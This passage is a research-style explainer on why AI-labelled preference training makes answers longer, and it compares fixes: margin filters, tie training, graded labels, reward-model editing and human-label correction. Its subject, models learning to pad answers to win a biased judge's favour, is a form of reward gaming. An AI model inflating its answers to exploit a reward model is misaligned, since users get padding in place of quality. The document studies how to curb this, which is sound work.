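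One of these tests comes close to varying how alike the answers are. When both answers to a prompt followed the same instructions, they were less diverse and harder to rank, and the final model's answers were 1,276 characters long. Giving each answer its own instructions cut this to 1,217 characters and raised the length-controlled win rate from 10.8% to 12.3%. The shorter answers fit the close-pair explanation, but the difference is only 59 characters. A further variation made the two sets of instructions more alike in later rounds, which should have produced closer pairs, but answers got slightly shorter, at 1,187 characters, and the win rate rose to 15.2%.

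### What each explanation predicts without close pairs

The explanations differ most clearly in what should happen if a developer repeated one of these runs and left the close pairs out.

| Explanation | Expected result without close pairs |
|---|---|
| The labeller uses length mainly to settle near-ties | Most of the growth disappears |
| The labeller favours length on all pairs | Growth continues, perhaps more slowly at first |
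| DPO exaggerates any small lead in length | Growth continues if the chosen answers in clear pairs are longer |
| The implicit reward adds up over tokens | Growth continues |
| Better answers need more words | Growth continues, and quality rises with it |
| A few popular features crowd out the rest | Growth continues unless the clear pairs reward a wider mix |

Close pairs are the main cause only in the first row, and none of the experiments above included this test. Several explanations can be true at once. For example, a labeller might slightly favour length on every pair, and DPO might then exaggerate that preference.

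*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up to self-rewarding training, provides the closest substitute for the missing test. Its training method selects a shorter answer as the winner when the judge's scores are close. Without this rule, answers grew longer, the raw win rate rose and the length-controlled win rate fell. Choices between answers with close scores can evidently affect how long a model's answers become.

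That still doesn't show that the judge's choices on close pairs caused the growth. The rule replaces those choices with a preference for short answers, which would hold length down even if the judge had been labelling close pairs at random. Dropping the close pairs, or labelling them by coin flip, would be a cleaner comparison.

### Would current training show the same growth?

These runs used models from 2023 and 2024, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and several runs relied on PairRM or the implicit reward instead of an AI judge. Shen and colleagues found that stronger starting models generally had fewer length problems. Judges have also changed. In 2026, Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdicts across 21 judges, and Lukassen and colleagues found that current judges penalize padding.

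Open recipes also show that AI labels don't have to favour longer answers. In the *Tulu 3* preference data, which GPT-4o labelled, chosen answers averaged 443.9 tokens and rejected ones 441.3. By the $m_z/\beta$ estimate, this 2.6-token difference would lengthen answers by only about 6% under ordinary DPO with $\beta = 0.1$. *Olmo 3* builds one of its datasets from a contrast between models, much as the size rule does, so a judge's length preference has less influence on the labels.

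Length growth may therefore be weaker in current training than in the 2024 runs, but a dataset with balanced lengths doesn't rule it out over repeated rounds. The model writes new answers each round, and the preferred ones can again be a few tokens longer. With a judge that penalises padding, the same process could instead make answers a little shorter every round, including answers that needed the extra words.

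## Does removing or neutralising close pairs stop the bias?

No experiment has yet shown that dropping close pairs stops a judge's bias from reaching the trained model. When researchers kept only pairs with wide score margins, answers still got longer, but by a smaller amount. Balancing the labels on close pairs has better support. In controlled tasks, it removes most of a model's reliance on a surface feature, even when the model learned that reliance from clear pairs.

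### Dropping pairs with small margins

In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) varied how wide the judge's margin had to be before a pair entered the training data. They trained Llama 3.1 8B for three rounds. In each round, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o rated them from 0 to 6 alongside an answer of its own. Highly rated answers became the chosen ones, and answers rated far enough below them became the rejected ones. They then updated the model with DPO. Before training, the model's answers averaged 2,237 characters and its length-controlled win rate was 31.7%.

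| Minimum margin | Pairs | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) | Average rating of rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 36.6% | 2,978 | 3.70 |
| 2 | 55,402 | 37.7% | 2,931 | 3.39 |
| 3 | 24,926 | 39.0% | 2,619 | 2.01 |
| 4 | 13,575 | 37.4% | 2,551 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 1,815 | 38.1% | 2,542 | 0.92 |

Training only on pairs that GPT-4o had rated at least five points apart produced answers 436 characters shorter than training with a one-point margin, as the close-pair explanation predicts. But the answers were still 305 characters longer than before training. The five-point filter, the strictest, kept 1.2% of the pairs and produced 41% of the growth seen with the one-point margin.

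The sweep can't show how much the close pairs contributed. A looser filter keeps more pairs and so also adds training updates. The share of pairs in which GPT-4o's own, typically shorter, answer was chosen also varied, from about 30% at the two lowest margins to 35–38% at the others. Each setting had a single run, and two other runs with a margin of two, using different training pipelines, ended at 3,786 and 5,324 characters, a much wider spread than across the whole sweep. No run was unfiltered, so even the loosest setting left out pairs that GPT-4o had rated equal.

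The study's main runs test the same idea more crudely. They used a margin of two (relaxed to one when the model's own answer beat GPT-4o's), yet Mistral 7B's answers grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters over three rounds. A filter of this kind clearly doesn't prevent length growth, though close pairs may still add to it.

### Why the judge's own margin is a poor filter

A filter like this removes pairs that the judge scored alike, which aren't always the pairs that are alike in quality. The earlier judge model, with score $aq + bz$ for quality $q$ and length $z$, shows how much the difference matters. Let A's lead in score be $u = a\,\Delta q + b\,\Delta z$, with $\Delta q$ and $\Delta z$ independent and normally distributed around zero. Among pairs with a given $u$, the average leads are

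$$E[\Delta q \mid u] = \frac{a\,\mathrm{Var}\,\Delta q}{\mathrm{Var}\,u}\,u, \qquad E[\Delta z \mid u] = \frac{b\,\mathrm{Var}\,\Delta z}{\mathrm{Var}\,u}\,u.$$

The average leads in quality and length both grow in proportion to $u$, so their ratio is the same at every margin. If the judge always picks the higher score, dropping pairs with a small $u$ does not change the balance between quality and length in the first update. Keeping only the tenth of pairs with the widest margins would make both average leads about 2.6 times as large. This fits the large effect of so few pairs in the margin-five run.

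A filter on true quality would do much better. With $a = 2$, $b = 0.5$ and standard deviations of 0.5 for quality and 1 for length, the first update pushes equally towards both. If the trainer kept only pairs with a true quality gap above 0.5, about a third of the data, the push towards quality would be roughly 27 times the push towards length. So when a filter on the judge's margin fails to remove a bias, pairs close in true quality may still be the source of it. Testing this properly requires a measure of quality that doesn't share the judge's preferences, such as careful human grades.

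### Close pairs can still be useful

Discarding close pairs also discards any information they contain about quality. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the ratings in UltraFeedback to sort pairs by margin. When they trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three bands, narrower margins gave lower win rates. Their alternative, MixDPO, applies DPO to the pairs with wider margins, starting with the widest, and then uses supervised fine-tuning on the closest 7,387, making the chosen answer more likely and ignoring the rejected one.

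| Training of Llama 3 8B | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| MixDPO, closest tenth swapped with next-closest | 8.7% | 30.3% |

The last row is the most informative. To test the effect of noisy ratings, the researchers gave the closest tenth of the pairs to DPO and the next-closest tenth to fine-tuning. Each method still got about as much data as before, but the length-controlled win rate dropped by 5.7 points. This suggests that DPO does particular harm on the very closest pairs, although the result comes from one run. In a separate comparison, fine-tuning on the close pairs gave a better length-controlled win rate than stopping after the clear ones, so the close pairs did contain useful information.

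However, the harm may come from likelihood displacement rather than judge bias. Pang and colleagues point to this effect, in which DPO lowers the probability of the chosen answer as well as the rejected one. It tends to happen when the two answers are very similar, and it could happen even if every label were right.

Fine-tuning also limits the effect of a biased label, because it trains the model to imitate the chosen answers and doesn't exaggerate how they differ from the rejected ones. On the HH dialogues, DPO roughly doubled the length of the answers, whereas fine-tuning would only move it towards the average length of the chosen ones. Pang and colleagues credit their fine-tuning stage with countering overlong answers, but the win rates don't obviously support this. The raw win rate exceeds the length-controlled rate by 22 points for MixDPO and 7 for DPO, and a wider gap usually means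 that length explains more of the wins.

They also ran DPO on 2,000 pairs whose two answers had identical ratings. Llama's raw win rate fell from 10.2% to 6.3% when both answers were good and to 7.6% when both were poor, while Mistral's rose slightly. If training on these labels had made Llama pad its answers, its raw win rate would probably have risen. But the choice of winner in each pair was presumably arbitrary, so the experiment tested random labels on ties rather than biased ones.

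### Labelling the same pair both ways

Tie training keeps close pairs but changes their labels. The trainer takes two answers that are equal in substance but differ in a surface feature, and labels each the winner half the time. Moya and colleagues proposed the method along with their analysis of how DPO learns surface features.

Let $d$ be A's lead over B in length, $w$ the weight that the model has learned to give length, and $m = \beta w d$ A's resulting lead in implicit reward. The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$ if the label says A and $-\log\sigma(-m)$ if it says B. With one label each way, the average is

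$$\ell = -\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big].$$

Its slope with respect to $m$ is $\tfrac12[\sigma(m) - \sigma(-m)]$, which equals $\tfrac12\tanh(m/2)$. A small change in $w$ changes $m$ by $\beta d$ times as much, so the gradient with respect to $w$ is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right) d.$$

Training moves $w$ against the gradient. Suppose the model favours length, so $w$ is positive. Then $m$ and $d$ are both positive if A is the longer answer and both negative if it is the shorter one. Their product is positive either way, so the gradient is positive and $w$ falls. If the model favours short answers, $w$ is negative and rises by the same reasoning. At $w = 0$ the gradient is zero and the pair has no effect.

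The same calculation works for any mix of labels. If a share $p$ of them favours A, the gradient is

$$\beta\,\big(\sigma(m) - p\big)\,d,$$

and the push stops when $\sigma(m) = p$. Balanced labels stop at a lead of zero. If the longer answer wins 69.5% of the time, as it did with the *PRIMEAPE* judges on human ties, the push stops at a lead of 0.82 in log-odds. If it wins every time, the push never stops. The same close pairs, with the same text, can therefore teach a bias under one-sided labels and remove it under balanced ones.

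Training on close pairs that a judge has labelled by coin flip amounts to tie training. The labels have no average effect at the first update, when $m$ is zero, but they counteract any preference for length that the model later learns from other pairs. Dropping close pairs removes this counteracting effect, so it may make the bias worse if their labels are close to random. It should help if their labels are more biased than the rest of the data.

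Ties can usually only reduce a bias, since the other pairs keep teaching it. While scores are small, Moya and colleagues show that the fraction of the original reliance left after tie training is at most

$$\frac{\alpha\,V}{\alpha\,V + (1-\alpha)\,V_{\text{tie}}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of ordinary pairs, and $V$ and $V_{\text{tie}}$ are the average squared differences in the surface feature in ordinary pairs and in ties. If a quarter of the data are ties and both kinds of pair differ equally in length, up to 75% of the reliance remains. If the average squared difference is five times as large in the ties, at most 37.5% remains. The best ties are therefore equal in quality and as different as possible in style.

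### How well tie training works

In the first tests, making ties a quarter of the small neural network's training data raised its accuracy from about 25% to about 70% when the link between surface features and quality reversed. In the hotel task, training with ties raised Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's accuracy from 64.2% to 86.7% when the link reversed and from 74.0% to 82.9% when there was no link, without lowering it when the link held. The higher accuracy under reversal than with no link may mean that training with ties overcorrected the bias, leaving the model with a slight preference for the opposite details.

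*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) checked for this with a new version of the hotel task. Seven irrelevant details, such as the building's age and the size of the lobby, tracked a hotel's value in 85% of cases. To make a tie, the researchers copied the better hotel's profile, replaced only those seven details, and chose the winner by coin flip. A second task used pairs from a safety dataset in which one answer was safe and the other harmful. The researchers inserted small blue diamond emojis, usually more in the safe answer. Each tie in this task paired the safe answer with a copy that had no diamonds.

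The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct after training on 5,000 ordinary pairs plus the ties.

| Ties added | Hotels, link reversed | Hotels, no link | Emojis, link reversed | Emojis, no link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 73.4% | – | 71.1% |
| 500 at random | 74.6% | 85.7% | 59.3% | 77.5% |
| 500 selected | 92.1% | 92.9% | 68.4% | 81.3% |
| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 95.8% | 75.5% | 84.0% |

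With all 2,000 ties, the hotel model was about equally accurate in both conditions, so it had stopped relying on the details rather than reversing its preference. This is consistent with a direct measurement on new pairs of equally good hotels, where the mean squared lead in implicit reward was 27.4 without ties and 0.48 with all of them, so a typical lead shrank from about 5.2 to 0.7.

The selected ties were those on which a model trained without ties had the largest lead $|m|$ for one answer. They work better because a tie produces no gradient when the model already gives neither answer a lead. Finding them requires only the probabilities that the two models give each answer.

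The model learned to rely on irrelevant details even though the original data had no near-ties and no biased judge. In every ordinary hotel pair, one hotel was clearly better and the label was correct. Tie training can therefore remove a reliance that close pairs did not help create, so its success is not evidence that they caused it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, adding a few hundred similar pairs, all labelled in favour of a format, created a strong preference for that format.

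The method also has practical limits. Adding ties to an already trained model worked better than including them from the start when there were few ties, but worse when there were many. With 100 ties, the model scored 67.3% on reversed hotels when the ties were added later, compared with 55.9% when they were included from the start. With 2,000 ties, the scores were 80.2% and 95.3%. Adding ties later did not reduce the model's leads on equal hotels, regardless of how many were added. In the emoji task, the full set of ties lowered accuracy on ordinary test pairs from 96.1% to 92.6%, presumably because the model had been using the emojis to find the right answer. The tasks were also artificial, and the researchers knew the surface feature and could change it without changing anything else.

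### Who decides that two answers are equal?

Using the AI judge to find ties would largely defeat the purpose. With $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$, the judge scores two answers equally when one is one unit longer and a quarter of a unit worse. A model that had copied the judge's preferences exactly would also be indifferent between them, so $m$ would be zero and training on the pair would not change the bias. Commenters on *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* reach a similar conclusion, that ties chosen by a careful but imperfect standard can remove features that fool only a hasty reader but can't take the model beyond that standard.

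Editing an answer avoids part of this problem, because removing headings or emojis leaves the advice unchanged. Length is harder to edit this way, because adding words without information may also make the answer worse, and the pair is then no longer a tie.

If a dataset already has trustworthy ties, the loss can use them without coin flips. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, replaced the Bradley–Terry formula with two older models that give ties a probability of their own. In one of these, due to Davidson, the chance of a tie is

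$$\frac{\nu}{e^{m/2} + e^{-m/2} + \nu},$$

where $\nu$ sets how common ties are. The chance is highest at $m = 0$, so a labelled tie pulls the two implicit rewards together, much as balanced labels do. In translation and summarisation, the new losses could take labelled ties without the drop in performance that the same pairs caused under ordinary DPO.

### Graded verdicts

When a judge has to name a winner, a slight preference is recorded as a certain one. Suppose the judge gives the longer answer a 55% chance of being better. If the pipeline always stores the likelier winner, the longer answer wins every such pair, and training keeps pushing its reward further above the shorter answer's without limit. If the pipeline stores 0.55 as the label instead, the push stops once the reward gap reaches 0.20, the log-odds of 0.55. Graded labels change every pair a little and close pairs the most,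 but they don't remove the judge's underlying preference.

AI judges can supply such grades. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had judges score answers from 1 to 9 and recorded the probability the judge gave each score. They also had judges compare answers directly. In 92 of 120 tests across the two methods, averaging over the judge's probabilities predicted the right winner better than taking its most likely judgment.

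Much of the difference came from apparent ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores were equal on 17% of RewardBench pairs, but on those pairs its average scores favoured the right answer 72% of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 35% and 69%. Discarding every pair with equal most likely scores would therefore throw away information about quality. But these pairs have known winners and only look equal to the judge, so the result is weak evidence about true near-ties, where the same small differences in average score could just as easily reflect length.

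Asking the judge to reason first can undo the benefit of graded labels. When GPT-4o explained itself before comparing two answers, the average standard deviation of its verdict fell from 0.065 to 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. With so little spread, a graded verdict is almost the same as a forced choice. None of these tests trained a model on the graded labels, so it is still unknown whether the labels reduce padding in practice.

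### Editing the reward model

Another approach leaves the labels alone and corrects the reward model afterwards. A reward model computes its score by multiplying an internal description of the answer, a long list of numbers $h$, by a list of weights $w_r$. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, use examples and controlled rewrites to find the direction $C$ in which $h$ moves as an attribute such as length or confidence varies. They then remove some of the weight along that direction:

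$$w_r' = w_r - \lambda\,\frac{w_r\cdot C}{C\cdot C}\,C.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the weights no longer respond to movement along $C$. For each attribute, the method uses the strength that changes scores most without reducing accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than a set amount.

They then trained two language models by reinforcement learning, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model before and after editing. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the results for quality from 1 to 10 and for unnecessary verbosity.

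| Model and reward | Quality | Verbosity | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B, original reward | 4.29 | 0.74 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B, edited reward | 4.53 | 0.58 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original reward | 4.02 | 0.70 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, edited reward | 4.01 | 0.55 | 291 |

The edit removed about four fifths of Qwen's growth in answer length, and quality went up. Llama kept its gain in quality while its answers became shorter than before training. At least in these runs, most of the extra words did not improve quality, although the evidence comes from a single AI judge.

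The edit applies to every answer, regardless of how close any pair was. It shows that a trainer can remove much of the harm without changing close pairs. It doesn't show which pairs caused the reward model's preference, because the weight on length would look the same whether it came from ties or clear wins.

Liu and colleagues also compared their edit with a baseline based on RRM, a method that adds artificial ties made from answers to other prompts. On three tests where surface features can mislead a reward model, the RRM baseline raised average accuracy by 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6 points, compared with 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 for the edit. Two answers to unrelated prompts usually differ in substance as well as surface features, so this result isn't evidence against ties made by careful editing.

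### A small set of human labels

A trainer who has a few human labels can use them to correct many AI ones. The corrected loss is the average loss over all pairs with the AI labels, plus an adjustment from the pairs that people have also labelled:

$$\text{average}_{\text{all}}\big[L_{\text{AI}}\big] + \text{average}_{\text{human-labelled}}\big[L_{\text{human}} - L_{\text{AI}}\big].$$

If people label a random sample of the pairs, the two AI terms cancel on average and leave the loss that human labels would have given. The method works on all pairs, and nobody has to name the surface feature in advance.

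Measuring a judge's length bias against human labels can take fairly few labels. If the judge picks the longer answer on 69% of close pairs and people pick it on 50%, then with 500 close pairs labelled by both, the standard error of the estimated 19-point difference is only about 3 points. Separating the human labels for close and clear pairs would also help show where the bias occurs. A judge that uses length only to break ties would agree with people on clear pairs and favour longer answers on close ones, while a judge with a constant preference for length would show it on both.

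The correction carries over the biases of the people who supply the labels. Ferrara and colleagues' annotators favoured longer answers slightly more than this 69% judge does, so correcting the judge with labels like theirs would make the trained model's answers slightly longer.
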